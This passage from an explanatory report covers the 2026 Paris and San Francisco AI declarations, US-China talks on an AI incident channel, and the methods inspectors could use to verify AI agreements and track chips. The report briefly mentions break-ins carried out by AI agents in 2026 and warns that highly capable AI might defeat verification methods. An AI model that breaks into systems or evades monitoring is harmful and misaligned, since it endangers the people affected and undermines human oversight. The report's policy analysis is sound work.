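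The leaders of nine countries signed: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The lists published on the day differed slightly. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relies on a Canadian government statement, names only six countries but adds the company Sakana AI and four civil society groups.

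The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit. Neither did xAI or any Chinese developer. Bessent joined the online meeting that produced the declaration, but the EU had no official representative there, according to Arab48.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The declaration could still matter if the common framework is finished, because governments could write the framework into law or use it to decide which foreign models to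 admit.

The San Francisco Declaration, which the US State Department announced six days after the Paris one, has a different purpose. VOA (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling, disruption and economic pressure. The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Several make chips or chip-making equipment, or are building large data centres, so the group could put real pressure on outsiders. But the declaration has no rule on how to test or contain a model. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groups.

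### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He compared AI with other activities that cross borders and said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency. Sedensky reports that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Excluding them made the talks easier but removed the most obvious concession the United States could offer in return for stricter rules.

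Six days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

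In mid-November the incident channel still wasn't operating. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The omission matters because a government might not warn a rival about a dangerous accident if it expected the rival to publicise or exploit it.

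Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, which probably goes further than Trump's own, vaguer account of the talks. VOA reports that, around the same time, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also called for care, saying that the technology had "some bad elements".

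Xi repeated his call to keep AI under human control. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described has no published text.

These positions are compatible if both governments want to prevent accidents but neither wants an outside body to supervise its companies. The two governments could then warn each other about incidents and compare tests. An organisation like the IAIO would require Trump to accept something he has publicly rejected.

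### What inspectors would have to check

Rules about AI development are process rules, so inspectors would need evidence of what happened inside data centres. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm both that a country had accurately described the work it declared, including the results of safety tests, and that nobody was doing large-scale work without declaring it.

The working paper identifies six largely independent methods, which apply to work that uses thousands of chips for months. It draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

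| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which models, data and code a chip ran | Some features are common, but hard technical problems remain |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and needs trusted computers to repeat samples of the work |
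| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations and hidden projects | Could start soon, but depend on someone speaking up |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Could start soon, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | The same | Agencies already do similar work, but find it hard to share proof |

Countries could begin by relying on people to check compliance and add monitoring equipment later. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could evade the chip-based methods until research advances substantially. China would also have to trust security features in chips designed by an American company. Even perfect monitoring would not show whether a model that passes the agreed tests is safe, a question the paper sets aside.

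AI agreements are probably harder to enforce against undeclared work than against declared work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight enforcement proposals and concludes that governments could track new chips, because production depends on so few companies, including ASML, TSMC and the three firms that make the necessary memory. Finding chips that somebody already owns is harder.

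The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to track the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips using permits, company documents and satellite images. It located facilities holding 15% of them and traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments with inspectors and spies should do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

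Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps halving every eight months, work that needs 10,000 chips today could run on 750 in two and a half years. Those 750 chips would use less than one megawatt at the same power per chip and might fit in an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. An early agreement would help because inspectors could register existing chips while violations still required large data centres, then track new chips from the factory.

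If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, they can still check that it is switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this as a last resort. Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously, and owners would have to turn off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Checking that chips are off is technically simpler than examining models, but idle chips earn nothing, so a government would accept this rule only if it considered the danger very serious.

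### Whether an agreement is likely

Optimists can point out that rivals have made agreements about dangerous technology before. Baker and colleagues cite how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two countries were still competing, but both had seen how badly things could go. An AI accident could have a similar effect, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have already led the US government to propose an alert system. Trager and colleagues note that the major powers also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from smaller groups that could threaten them.

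Agreement could bring commercial benefits too. The United States restricts whole countries' access to chips partly because it can't see how buyers use them. If inspectors could verify how the chips were used, American companies might be able to sell more of them abroad without helping foreign armies. This would give both governments a reason to pay for the monitoring equipment.

Sceptics have a stronger case on timing. The monitoring equipment isn't ready, while the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it may be very difficult to build verification methods that highly capable AI can't defeat. Companies and armies also want to use AI every day, whereas nuclear arms control dealt with weapons that governments hoped never to use. A country that gave up a few warheads could still deter an attack, but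 one that paused AI development might fear falling behind permanently.

Even a narrow agreement would provide some evidence about which side of the debate is right. If Washington or Beijing warned the other about an accident like the Hugging Face break-in before the press reported it, that would be a small sign of trust. If neither used the agreed channel during the next serious incident, it would be hard to believe they would let inspectors into their data centres.
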